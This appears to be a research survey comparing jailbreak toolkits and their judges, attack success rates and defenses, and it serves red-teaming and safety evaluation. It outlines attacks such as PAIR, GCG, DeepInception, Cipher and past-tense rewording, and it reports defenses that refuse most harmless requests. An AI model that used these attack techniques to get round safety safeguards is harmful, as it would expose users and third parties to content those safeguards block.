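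In EasyJailbreak's test, Llama Guard rarely counted a failed attack as a success. But in *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that take several turns of conversation, a Llama Guard judge marked many harmless answers as unsafe. GPT-4.1-mini had a much lower false positive rate on that benchmark but agreed less with the human labels overall. The two tests may have used different versions of Llama Guard, but the results are still a reason to recheck a judge for each new kind of attack.

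### How far judges agree

PandaGuard, a Chinese toolkit released after EasyJailbreak, can apply several judges to the same responses. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used it to compare a rule-based judge with three language models: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. The rule-based judge checked the start of each response for refusal phrases. The language models all had the same instructions and scored each response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

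Shen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two judges will sometimes agree by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P*ₒ is the share of responses on which the judges agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one labels a response a success. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.071 to 0.126 between the rule-based judge and the language models.

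Kappa can be this low even when the judges' decisions are related, if one judge is much stricter than the other. For example, if a rule-based judge accepts 50 of 100 responses and a language model accepts 10, eight of which the rule-based judge also accepts, they agree on 56 responses. Chance alone would produce agreement on 50, so kappa is (0.56 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.12. PandaGuard's judges followed a similar pattern, with the rule-based judge consistently giving much higher ASRs.

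The three language models' verdicts agreed only moderately, even with identical instructions. GPT-4o was stricter than the other two. Across all the judges, verdicts agreed more on sexual content and harassment than on hacking and economic harm, where a response can look like ordinary technical or financial information.

Davis and colleagues found larger gaps between smaller judges. They gave three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters the same instructions and used each to evaluate several attacks on a Qwen2 model. For I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, the ASR was 6% with one judge, 10% with another and 88% with the third. For PAIR, it ranged from 8% to 84%. But they reran each attack for each judge, and that judge also guided the attack if the method required one, so some of the variation may come from different responses rather than different verdicts on the same response.

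To reduce this variation, they proposed a judge in which a language model sees only the response and writes the request that the response would answer. The judge compares this reconstruction with five decoys, which resemble the original request but are for something slightly different. If the reconstruction matches the original and wins most comparisons, the attack counts as a success. With this judge, the gap between the highest and lowest ASR for I-GCG fell from 82 points to 12.

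This method rarely counts a refusal as a successful attack, but it misses many successes. Its average error was 0.425, on a scale from 0 to 1, for responses that people had labeled as substantive answers to the request. It is therefore better suited to checking a claim that an attack works than to showing that a model is safe.

### Successes with nothing in them

Attacks other than translation can also score well with empty answers. In *AISafetyLab*, a paper on a toolkit that covers both attacks and defenses, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks on Vicuna-7B, using 50 requests from HarmBench and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. DeepInception, an attack that hides the request inside layers of fiction, had an ASR of 70% without a defense, and 40% and 42% against two of the stronger defenses. Zhang and colleagues found that many responses under such defenses contained only fictional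 stories or repeated the question, with no precise or potentially harmful information. The defenses may therefore have worked better than the ASRs suggest, but the ASRs can't be corrected because Zhang and colleagues don't report how many responses were like this.

JailMeter, which appeared in July 2026, tries to remove this kind of padding before it judges a response. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, count a success only if the response gives a complete answer to the original request. Their system divides the work among five "agents," each of which is GPT-4o mini with different instructions:

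1. A segmentation agent splits the response into units of meaning, such as a disclaimer or a single step.
2. An extraction agent keeps the units that seem to answer the request.
3. A relevance agent scores how well the extract meets the request.
4. A conciseness agent scores how little unnecessary material it contains.
5. An evaluation agent judges the final extract.

The third and fourth agents send comments back to the extraction agent, which revises its selection. After each round, the program calculates a quality score:

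$$Q = s_{\text{rel}} - \beta\,(1 - s_{\text{con}})$$

Here *s*₍rel₎ and *s*₍con₎ are the scores for relevance and conciseness, both between 0 and 1, and β sets the penalty for padding. With β at 0.5, an extract that scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.6 for conciseness has a quality of 0.7. If a revision raises conciseness to 0.9 without lowering relevance, the quality rises to 0.85. The loop stops when the score no longer improves or after a set number of rounds.

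To test JailMeter, Huang and colleagues ran 11 jailbreak methods on 60 requests against GPT-4o mini. They discarded responses with obvious refusal phrases and labeled 330 of the rest. Three annotators independently checked a sample of 100 and agreed closely, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.86. In the table below, precision is the share of accepted responses that were real successes, and recall is the true positive rate.

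| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | 97.27% | 93.24% | 94.52% |
| JailMeter, small version | 95.15% | 88.00% | 90.41% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 80.30% | 53.45% | 84.93% |
| StrongREJECT's scoring instructions | 80.89% | 69.23% | 25.71% |
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 77.88% | 0% | 0% |
| JailbreakRadar's instructions | 29.09% | 23.61% | 98.63% |

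The combination of refusal phrases and Llama Guard missed every real success but was still almost 78% accurate, because about 78% of the labeled responses were failures. The judge in JailbreakRadar, another jailbreak benchmark, accepted nearly every real success but also accepted most of the failures.

JailMeter leads partly because the human labels follow the same standard it applies, so a judge with a looser or stricter standard scores lower even when it applies its own standard correctly. The test also covers responses from only one victim model. Still, the extraction steps seem to help, since the evaluation agent alone was 87.88% accurate under the same standard and a single round of extraction without feedback raised that to 90.91%.

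The results also depend on the model behind the agents. Accuracy fell to 91.21% with GPT-4o, although it is more capable than GPT-4o mini, and to 79.39% with a small Qwen model that missed nearly all the successes. The newer GPT-5.1 identified none of the real successes when given StrongREJECT's instructions. Huang and colleagues think a more capable model may apply strict instructions more strictly.

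JailMeter needs about ten model calls and 54 seconds for each response. The small version, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the whole process, takes one call and 19 seconds. When Huang and colleagues used it to rescore the 11 methods on 12 models, several had much lower attack success rates than their original papers reported. These methods tended to rewrite or split up the request, and the victim model often answered the altered version instead of the original.

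### Attacks that exploit the judge

An attack that makes many attempts, or uses a judge's scores to choose its next prompt, can find the judge's mistakes instead of the model's weaknesses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined this with five attacks, four open-weight models and 100 HarmBench requests. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, randomly changes characters in a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions.

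The researchers ran an automatic StrongREJECT judge, then had people label 6,642 responses it had flagged as harmful. According to the paper's counts, only 1,437 of these, or 22%, were actually harmful (the text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups). The labelers counted a response as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, whereas JailMeter requires a complete answer.

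Four other judges, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, then assessed a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average they did only slightly better than chance, and changing the threshold for a success made little difference. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them reached the same wrong verdict.

The coin-flip result comes from a sample of responses that one judge had already accepted. The sample leaves out the plain refusals that judges usually get right, so the result doesn't apply to every response a toolkit collects. But an ASR is a count of accepted responses, so wrongly accepted responses inflate it.

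To estimate how much false positives inflate the attack success rate (ASR), *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each ASR by the judge's precision for that attack. A measured ASR of 90% falls to 18% if only a fifth of the accepted responses are harmful. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it. The method doesn't count real successes that the judge missed, so it can overcorrect. The paper also recommends collecting several accepted responses for each request instead of stopping at the first, which may well be a false positive.

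## Whether two toolkits give the same result for the same model

EasyJailbreak and AISafetyLab both include an attack called PAIR, but their reported success rates for it on the same downloaded model, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 (a small chat model built on Llama 2), differ by 35 percentage points. The judge is one possible reason. The toolkits also used different test requests, and their attack settings and code may have differed.

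### EasyJailbreak's benchmark

Zhou and colleagues compared 11 attack recipes on ten models using AdvBench, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. They took each attack's settings from its original paper. All ten models date from 2023, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

| Model | Mean ASR | Lowest recipe | Highest recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 0% | 75% |
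| Llama2-7B | 31% | 0% | 80% |
| Llama2-13B | 37% | 0% | 90% |
| Vicuna-7B | 77% | 28% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B | 83% | 17% | 100% |
| ChatGLM3 | 77% | 33% | 100% |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 36% | 100% |
| InternLM-7B | 71% | 10% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 40% | 100% |

The two Llama 2 models resisted about as well as GPT-4, while every other open-weight model had a mean ASR above 70%. Mistral-7B's high figure is unsurprising, since Mazeika and colleagues note that a slightly later version had no specific safety training. In both the Llama 2 and Vicuna families, the larger model resisted slightly less well than the smaller one. HarmBench also found no link between size and resistance within a family.

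Each model's mean combines attacks with very different success rates. Against GPT-4, the Cipher recipe succeeded on 75% of requests, while GCG and GPTFuzzer succeeded on none. The mean therefore also depends on which attacks the package includes. Averaged over all ten models, the long-tail encoding recipes succeeded 77% of the time, prompt optimization 64% and human design 47%, so adding another encoding attack would probably have raised the mean for most of the models.

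### Two sets of figures for one benchmark

The paper's abstract gives the average over all models and attacks as 60%, but its results section and table give 63%. The 63% figure is correct, because the 110 individual results average 62.8%.

The results table on EasyJailbreak's project page differs much more. It covers ten of the paper's 11 recipes, leaving out CodeChameleon, and has no AutoDAN result for three models. That leaves 97 results to compare with the paper. Of these, 64 are identical and 33 differ, 14 of them by 10 points or more. These are some of the largest differences:

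| Recipe and model | Paper | Project page |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer on GPT-3.5 | 35% | 86% |
| Cipher on ChatGLM3 | 78% | 32% |
| Cipher on Mistral-7B | 97% | 60% |
| Cipher on Vicuna-7B | 28% | 57% |
| AutoDAN on Llama2-7B | 51% | 25% |
| PAIR on Llama2-7B | 27% | 52% |

All 33 differences come from five recipes: GPTFuzzer, Cipher, AutoDAN, PAIR and ICA. The other five recipes match on every model, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues reran or rescored some attacks but not the others. The project page doesn't include CodeChameleon, which suggests that its table is the older one, though the table is undated.

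A change of judge could explain the GPTFuzzer figures, which are never lower on the page than in the paper. It would not easily explain the Cipher figures, which are higher on the page for one model and lower for five. A copying error is also possible, because the last two rows of the table look almost swapped. According to the README on Ecosyste.ms, users can download the raw results of all 11 recipes on all ten models, which would let them recount the figures.

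Missing results can also distort the averages. AutoDAN's mean is 89% on the page and 75% in the paper, but the page has no AutoDAN results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama2-13B. The paper's mean for the other seven models is 90%.

### Ten attacks on Vicuna-7B

Ten of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran on Vicuna-7B-v1.5 with AISafetyLab also appear in EasyJailbreak's benchmark. The table compares the results for the model without any defense. AISafetyLab's results come from 50 HarmBench requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

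| Attack | EasyJailbreak | AISafetyLab | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiLingual | 94% | 36% | +58 |
| Jailbroken | 100% | 46% | +54 |
| DeepInception | 29% | 70% | −41 |
| PAIR | 99% | 64% | +35 |
| ICA | 51% | 24% | +27 |
| GCG | 94% | 82% | +12 |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 92% | +8 |
| Cipher | 28% | 33.8% | −6 |
| GPTFuzzer | 93% | 88% | +5 |
| ReNeLLM | 77% | 72% | +5 |
| **Mean** | **76.5%** | **60.8%** | **+16** |

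The two toolkits' results differ by about 25 points on average, ignoring direction. The toolkits also rank the attacks differently. Jailbroken ties for first place in EasyJailbreak and comes seventh in AISafetyLab. Of the 43 pairs of attacks without a tie, the toolkits rank 15 in the opposite order.

Results for the five attacks that search for a working prompt (PAIR, GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM) differ between the toolkits by 13 points on average, compared with 37 for the other five, which use ready-made prompts. The gap is smaller for the searches even though they have more settings to vary. Vicuna is easy to break, so repeated attempts often succeed in either toolkit, while a ready-made prompt isn't revised if it fails.

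HarmBench also tested Vicuna-7B-v1.5, with three of these attacks and TAP. Its 400 text requests include 200 "standard" ones, which resemble those in AdvBench.

| Attack | EasyJailbreak | AISafetyLab | HarmBench, standard requests | HarmBench, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 94% | 82% | 90.0% | 65.5% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 92% | 89.5% | 66.0% |
| PAIR | 99% | 64% | 65.5% | 53.5% |
| TAP | – | 76% | 67.3% | 51.0% |

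On standard requests, the results from HarmBench and AISafetyLab differ by at most 9 points on all four attacks. EasyJailbreak's results are close to theirs on GCG and AutoDAN but more than 30 points higher on PAIR.

The toolkits no longer agree on AutoDAN when the target model is Llama 2. EasyJailbreak's paper reports 51% for the 7B model and 72% for the 13B model, while HarmBench reports 0.5% and 0.8%. Nguyen and colleagues got between 0% and 4% on the 7B model, depending on the judge. EasyJailbreak is the outlier, and even the 25% on its project page is far above the other results. A reader would conclude from EasyJailbreak's paper that AutoDAN often works on Llama 2, and from HarmBench that it almost always fails.

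### Sampling error

With 50 requests, each one moves AISafetyLab's ASR by 2 points. The usual 95% margin of error for a success rate *p* measured on *n* requests is:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 50 requests, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 14 percentage points either way when the attack success rate (ASR) is 50%, and 7.5 points when it is 92%. Cipher's 33.8% must have a different denominator, because 50 yes-or-no verdicts can only produce multiples of 2%.

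Zhou and colleagues do not say how many AdvBench requests they used. If they used all 520, the margin of error at an ASR of 50% would be about 4 percentage points. But Mazeika and colleagues count only 58 distinct behaviors in AdvBench, and near-duplicate requests will often succeed or fail together. If the 520 requests were only as informative as 58 independent ones, the margin would be about 13 points.

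On either assumption, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of 5 or 6 points between the toolkits, far below the observed 25. Sampling error could explain the gaps for GPTFuzzer, ReNeLLM and Cipher. GCG and AutoDAN are borderline. The gaps for MultiLingual, Jailbroken, DeepInception, PAIR and ICA are too large to be due to chance.

The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of requests. Many attacks also involve randomness, so a second run on the same requests could give a different ASR. AISafetyLab's results with defenses suggest that this variation may be large. Jailbroken's ASR rose from 46% with no defense to 72% with a defense that adds demonstrations to the prompt, and PAIR's rose from 64% to 82% with a different defense. Either the runs varied a lot, or the defenses changed the replies in a way that made Llama Guard 3 more likely to flag them.

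### Test requests

In HarmBench, the same attack on the same model can score very differently depending on the requests. Besides the standard requests, HarmBench has 100 "contextual" ones, which come with background text, and 100 that ask for copyrighted material. On Vicuna-7B, GCG scored 90% on standard requests, 80% on contextual ones and 2% on copyright ones. PAIR scored 65.5%, 82% and 1%, so GCG looks much stronger on standard requests but slightly weaker on contextual ones.

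The copyright figures are so low partly because HarmBench uses a different judge for them, which counts a response as a successful attack only if it contains the protected text. AISafetyLab's 50 requests probably included few copyright requests. If a quarter had been about copyright, as in the full set, AutoDAN could hardly have reached 92% unless Llama Guard 3's standard was much looser.

Without an attack, Vicuna seems to comply about as often with AdvBench requests as with HarmBench's standard requests. Mazeika and colleagues report that it complied with 21.5% of the standard requests. Nguyen and colleagues, who used a language model as judge, found that it complied with 24% of 50 AdvBench requests. The judges differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to expect gaps of 50 points.

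AISafetyLab's ASR of 24% for ICA is about the same as HarmBench's result for direct requests to Vicuna, so the attack may have added almost nothing. Neither toolkit's results table includes a row for unmodified requests, which would have shown how much the attack added.

A general difference in how hard the requests are cannot explain the pattern. Harder requests would tend to lower every attack's score, but DeepInception scored 41 points higher in AISafetyLab than in EasyJailbreak.

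### The judge

Nguyen and colleagues scored several of the same attacks on Vicuna-7B with three judges, using 50 AdvBench requests throughout:

| Attack | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 100% | 80% | 6% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 4% | 64% |
| PAIR | 96% | 44% | 34% |
| GCG | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| DeepInception | 78% | 0% | 32% |
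| ICA | 40% | 4% | 44% |
| No attack | 30% | 4% | 24% |

When an attack produced several responses to a request, as translation and PAIR did, the three methods also differed in how they selected among them. Some of the variation in those rows therefore comes from judging different responses.

The range for translation includes both toolkits' MultiLingual results, 94% and 36%. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 responses one of their scoring models had selected for Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses repeat a harmful request without answering it, so their scores depend heavily on whether the judge checks for harmful wording or for an answer.

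DeepInception's higher score in AISafetyLab could have a similar cause. Llama Guard 3 may flag a story about a crime as unsafe even if it contains no usable instructions, which would fit what Zhang and colleagues said about empty fiction in their results. GPT-4-turbo may have counted fewer of these stories as successful attacks.

The differences don't all go the same way, so one judge being stricter than the other is unlikely to explain them. If the judges are the cause, they must make different mistakes on different attacks. The error rates that EasyJailbreak measured for the original Llama Guard can't be used to correct AISafetyLab's figures, because a judge that detects only 64% of real successes could not produce an ASR of 92%.

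### Attack settings

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much settings alone can change a result. They ran PAIR on Mistral-7B with 100 HarmBench requests and one judge, varying only the template that instructs the attacking model and the number of rounds it had to refine its prompt. The attack success rate ranged from 17% to 69% across nine combinations.

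They propose reporting how far the best result exceeds the average:

$$\text{variant sensitivity} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

The sensitivity is 0 if every configuration does equally well, and approaches 1 if only one of many works. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, the mean was 39.7%, so the sensitivity was (69 − 39.7) / 69, or about 0.42. Different configurations also succeeded on different requests, and for 88% of requests at least one configuration succeeded. Two toolkits could therefore both run PAIR correctly on the same model with the same judge, and report 17% and 88%.

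That range is wider than the 35-point gap for PAIR on Vicuna. The choice of attacking model may also have contributed to that gap. Mazeika and colleagues replaced the commercial models that some attacks originally used with the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B, and they acknowledge that this can make an attack less effective. Zhou and colleagues do not name the attacking model in their benchmark, though their usage example uses GPT-4.

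The number of attempts can matter just as much for simpler attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed DeepInception five responses per request instead of one, its ASR on Vicuna rose from 32% to 66%. They also reduced the number of parallel searches from five to one in an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, and its ASR fell from 64% to 16%. Together, the two changes reversed the ranking of the attacks.

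Jailbroken may be another case of this, since EasyJailbreak's recipe contains 12 ways to transform a request. If each one worked 46% of the time, independently, at least one would work on about 99.9% of requests. So if EasyJailbreak tried all 12 and AISafetyLab only one, that difference alone could account for scores of 100% and 46%. This is only a possible explanation, because the transformations would not be independent and neither paper states how the results were combined.

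### Differences in code

Two implementations of an attack may behave differently even with identical settings. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolkit from the Technical University of Munich, reports that correcting text-handling errors raised the ASR by up to 28% on some models, with the same model weights, requests and attack algorithm. The paper illustrates the effect with GCG on Llama-2-7B.

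Much of the problem arises because attacks such as GCG change a prompt's tokens directly. A user can only type text, which the model's software then splits into tokens. Some token sequences can never result from typed text, because the software would split the same text differently. An attack may therefore find a sequence that works in the laboratory but that no user could send.

Earlier implementations tested the attack's text in isolation, so they missed token merges at the boundary between that text and the words around it. The Munich toolkit checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 runs of GCG, it rejected 2% more candidates than existing filters did, and this affected 94% of the runs.

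Running prompts in a batch can also change a model's answers. With standard software, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to a prompt in a batch as it did to the prompt alone only 19% of the time, even on settings meant to make its output deterministic. With the Munich team's corrected code, the answers matched 71% of the time. Different wording can change the verdict when a response is borderline.

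### What a shared attack name guarantees

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes ASR as a "bundled measurement" that depends on the requests, the model, the judge and the test protocol. EasyJailbreak and AISafetyLab used the same model but different requests and judges, and possibly different protocols. Chance does not explain the five largest gaps between their results, but the results do not show how much each other cause contributed. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of DeepInception, a different judge raised the ASR from 32% to 78%, and extra attempts raised it from 32% to 66%. Either change would nearly account for the gap between EasyJailbreak's 29% and AISafetyLab's 70%.

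A few tests could separate the causes. Scoring EasyJailbreak's saved Vicuna responses with Llama Guard 3 would show the effect of the judge. If both toolkits were run on the same 50 requests and scored by one judge, any remaining difference would come from settings, code or random variation. Matching the settings as well, over several runs, would show the effect of the code.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that ASRs are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and are measured accurately. They give the example of a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, which would be unfair however many patients took part. Similarly, testing thousands of requests would not make two toolkits' ASRs comparable if one toolkit allowed five attempts and the other allowed one.

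Attacks with the same name in two toolkits therefore share a general technique, such as translating the request or searching for a prompt with gradients. They can still differ in the number of attempts, the helper models and the rule for counting a success, so their ASRs and even their rankings can differ too. Large differences between models are more consistent across toolkits and studies. EasyJailbreak's mean ASR was 77% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for Llama2-7B. HarmBench also found Vicuna-7B weaker than Llama2-7B against every attack it ran on both, and Nguyen and colleagues found the same overall with all three of their judges.

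## Chinese toolkits released after EasyJailbreak

Four more toolkits from Chinese groups appeared between February 2025 and January 2026. Three include 11 of EasyJailbreak's 12 attacks, leaving out only CodeChameleon. Their results therefore show how well attacks from 2023 work against newer models and against defenses, which EasyJailbreak does not include.

Researchers at Tsinghua University and Beihang University released AISafetyLab in February 2025. It combines 13 attacks with 16 defenses, and Zhang and colleagues believed it was the first toolkit to include defenses. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences released PandaGuard in May 2025. Shen and colleagues used it to test 49 models, far more than earlier toolkits had covered. PandaGuard can also run a model with a defense in place as a chat service.

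*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, December 2025) comes from the AI institute of the telephone operator China Telecom. It includes 29 defenses, 19 judges, and 342 requests selected from existing benchmarks and sorted into 12 risk categories. The categories follow Chinese regulations and a national standard as well as international frameworks, so they include "political risk" and "commercial violations" alongside violence and cybersecurity.

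Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had helped build EasyJailbreak, released OpenRT in January 2026. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 37 attacks, including some that use images and some that take several turns of conversation. The toolkit runs many attacks in parallel, and in the main experiment it ran 25 at a time against each model.

| Toolkit | Attacks | Defenses | Judges | Models tested | Requests |
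|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyJailbreak (March 2024) | 12 | 0 | 7 | 10 | AdvBench |
| AISafetyLab (February 2025) | 13 | 16 | 7 | 1 | 50 from HarmBench |
| PandaGuard (May 2025) | 19 | 12 | 4 | 49 | 100 from JailbreakBench |
| TeleAI-Safety (December 2025) | 19 | 29 | 19 | 14 | 342 of its own selection |
| OpenRT (January 2026) | 37 | 0 | 2 types | 20 | 200 from HarmBench |

The judge count for EasyJailbreak is from Shen and colleagues. JailTrickBench (2024), a smaller system, focuses on how implementation details affect an attack. Wang and colleagues count seven attacks in it, all text-only and single-turn.

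### How the papers compare themselves with rivals

The counts in the table don't all measure the same thing. TeleAI-Safety's 19 judges include 11 chat models counted separately, whereas AISafetyLab counts a chat model with judging instructions as one judge, whichever model the user picks. PandaGuard's 19 attacks include five hand-written templates from a single website. Wang and colleagues say they count variants of a method only once.

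The papers on PandaGuard, TeleAI-Safety and OpenRT each include a table comparing the toolkit with its rivals, and each table favors the paper's own toolkit. In the PandaGuard paper, Shen and colleagues compare the numbers of attacks, defenses, judges, models and model interfaces. Their table shows PandaGuard ahead on attacks, models and interfaces, but AISafetyLab has more defenses and judges.

Chen and colleagues' table uses ticks and crosses instead of numbers. It has a column for methods that the toolkit's own developers invented, but none for the number of models, which is 49 for PandaGuard and 14 for their toolkit. OpenRT's table leaves out AISafetyLab and PandaGuard, and it has no column for defenses, which OpenRT lacks.

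The tables also contradict one another, and sometimes the papers they appear in:

- **PandaGuard's judges:** Chen and colleagues' table gives PandaGuard a cross for evaluation methods, but Shen and colleagues count four. Chen and colleagues' own introduction criticizes PandaGuard only for having a narrow range of them.
- **EasyJailbreak's attacks:** Wang and colleagues count 11, and Shen and colleagues count 12.
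- **HarmBench's defenses:** Shen and colleagues' table lists none, but their text describes HarmBench as implementing both attacks and defenses.
- **Ease of setup:** Wang and colleagues give a "high" rating to toolkits that users can set up with configuration files in the YAML format. They rate OpenRT "high" and TeleAI-Safety "medium," although TeleAI-Safety uses YAML files too.

### What happened to the four-part design

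AISafetyLab still divides an attack much as EasyJailbreak does. Its attack module has parts for setup, mutation, selection and feedback. PandaGuard and OpenRT treat each attack as a single unit and divide the experiment around it. PandaGuard's parts are the attacker, the defender, the victim model and the judge. OpenRT has six parts: the model, the dataset, the attack, the judge, an evaluator that calculates the overall scores, and an orchestrator that runs everything.

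This makes attacks simpler to add, because their code doesn't have to fit a cycle of selecting and mutating prompts. A developer registers an attack under a name, and users choose it in a configuration file. But attacks no longer share mutators or selection rules through a common scheme. The loss is probably small, since EasyJailbreak's recipes shared few of those parts.

### Blocking attacks and refusing harmless requests

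Three of AISafetyLab's 16 defenses retrain the model. The others work while the model is in use, by screening or changing the prompt, steering the model as it writes, or checking its reply. Zhang and colleagues ran all 13 attacks against Vicuna-7B with each defense. They also measured how often the defended model refused requests from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. A defense that refused everything would stop every attack, so a low ASR means little without this refusal rate.

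TeleAI-Safety has 13 of the same defenses, which Chen and colleagues also tested on Vicuna-7B. The table below gives average ASRs for the 12 attacks that appear in both papers' results.

| Defense | What it does | ASR, AISafetyLab | ASR, TeleAI-Safety | Harmless requests refused, AISafetyLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64% | 44% | 5.2% |
| Prompt Guard | Screens prompts with a classifier | 0% | 15% | 5.2% |
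| Goal Prioritization | Tells the model to put safety before helpfulness | 11% | 22% | 17.6% |
| RA-LLM | Deletes random parts of the prompt and checks the model's response | 12% | 13% | 93.2% |
| Self-Reminder | Adds a safety reminder | 23% | 18% | 17.6% |
| Erase and Check | Checks shortened versions of the prompt for harm | 24% | 16% | 99.6% |
| Aligner | Corrects the reply with a second model | 27% | 12% | 8.0% |
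| ICD | Adds examples of safe behavior | 31% | 13% | 13.2% |
| SafeDecoding | Favors safer words as the model writes | 33% | 28% | 14.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks improbable text | 35% | 24% | 5.2% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewrites the prompt | 38% | 22% | 3.6% |
| SmoothLLM | Combines replies to several altered prompts | 44% | 18% | 22.0% |
| DRO | Optimizes a safety instruction inside the model | 45% | 23% | 16.8% |
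| Safety tuning | Retrains the model on safe examples | 59% | 21% | 6.4% |

Chen and colleagues single out RA-LLM as one of the two best defenses, and it has the lowest average ASR of their 29 defenses. In AISafetyLab's test, however, it refused 93.2% of harmless requests (last column), which would make a model useless for many purposes. Chen and colleagues say their benchmark measures the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but their results tables report only attack success.

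Erase and Check did even worse, refusing 99.6% of the harmless requests while letting through about a quarter of the attacks. This may be because XSTest requests contain alarming words, which are easy to detect, while many jailbreaks disguise theirs.

Among the defenses found only in AISafetyLab, Self-Evaluation, which has the model check its own reply, had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 12.9% but refused 29.2% of harmless requests. Safe Unlearning, which trains a model to lose harmful knowledge, had an ASR of 14.8% and refused 20% of harmless requests.

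Prompt Guard is a classifier trained to recognize jailbreaks. In AISafetyLab's results, it stopped every attack, and the model refused no more harmless requests than it did without a defense. Those harmless requests came from XSTest and were plain questions that don't resemble jailbreaks. Harmless prompts that do, such as long role-playing games, would be a harder test for the classifier.

TeleAI-Safety's results for Prompt Guard are also less favorable. Prompt Guard cut PAIR's ASR from 74% to 1%, but it cut the ASR of LAA, an attack that adds text found by random search, only from 72% to 69%. In AISafetyLab's results, which label the same attack SAA, its ASR fell from 80% to zero. Since Prompt Guard either blocks a prompt or lets it through, the two toolkits may have used different thresholds or produced quite different prompts.

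The defense rankings in AISafetyLab and TeleAI-Safety are only moderately similar. The rank correlation between their 13 average ASRs is about 0.47, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Goal Prioritization ranks second in AISafetyLab and ninth in TeleAI-Safety, while Aligner ranks sixth in AISafetyLab and first in TeleAI-Safety. The toolkits used different requests and judges, so these ranks don't show which one is more accurate. TeleAI-Safety's ASRs without a defense match the averages across its 19 judges, whose ASRs for the same PAIR responses ranged from 2% to 98%.

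### Defenses that stop only some attacks

A defense's average can hide large differences between attacks. In AISafetyLab, the perplexity filter cut the success rate of GCG from 82% to 2% and of ReNeLLM from 72% to 2%, but left PAIR at 64% and DeepInception at 70%. PAIR and DeepInception produce fluent text, which the filter is not designed to block.

TeleAI-Safety shows a similar split for GCG and PAIR. Chen and colleagues also argue that the filter fails against Morpheus, their own multi-turn attack. Their discussion says Morpheus has an ASR of 33% under the filter, but their table lists 55%. The 33% is the figure for the attack in the next column.

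None of the 29 defenses in TeleAI-Safety did much against Past Tense, an attack that simply rewords the request. Its ASR was 54% on undefended Vicuna and between 35% and 54% with a defense. A more elaborate attack isn't necessarily harder to stop. GCG needs the model's gradients and long computation, but 12 of the defenses cut its ASR from 58% to 10% or less.

How attacks compare also depends heavily on the defense in these results. On undefended Vicuna in AISafetyLab, GCG and AutoDAN had similar ASRs, at 82% and 92%. Averaged over the 16 defenses, their ASRs were 18% and 56%.

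### What defenses cost

Shen and colleagues used PandaGuard to measure two other drawbacks of nine of its 12 defenses. The first was the extra computing, which they counted in tokens. SmoothLLM used up to five times as many tokens as the undefended model because it queries the model repeatedly. For comparison, they estimated how much computing it would take to have a language model check each finished reply.

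Some defenses also lowered the quality of ordinary answers, by up to 25%. Shen and colleagues measured this with AlpacaEval, which has a language model compare answers and calculates how often a given model's answers are preferred. Having the model itself examine possible harm greatly reduced ASR but noticeably worsened its answers. The perplexity filter preserved quality but gave less protection.

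Shen and colleagues recommend paraphrasing as a practical compromise, but Chen and colleagues call it one of the less effective defenses. It ranks tenth of the 13 shared defenses in both AISafetyLab and TeleAI-Safety. The choice of model for the rewriting might explain the difference. PandaGuard used Llama-3.1-8B, which has had safety training and may soften a harmful request or refuse to rewrite it.

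Across all 49 models, defenses typically cut the attack success rate by a third to a half. Models that were weak without them gained the most, so a result on Vicuna probably overstates how much the same defense would help a well-protected model.

### Which models resist best

The results of PandaGuard, TeleAI-Safety and OpenRT are broadly consistent on which models resist jailbreaks best. In PandaGuard, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had ASRs below 3% without a defense, while DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen3 model were above 20%. In TeleAI-Safety, Claude 3.5 had the lowest average ASR at 11%, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 21% and GPT-5 at 28%. Vicuna-7B and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 51% and 50%. In OpenRT, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average and two DeepSeek models had the highest.

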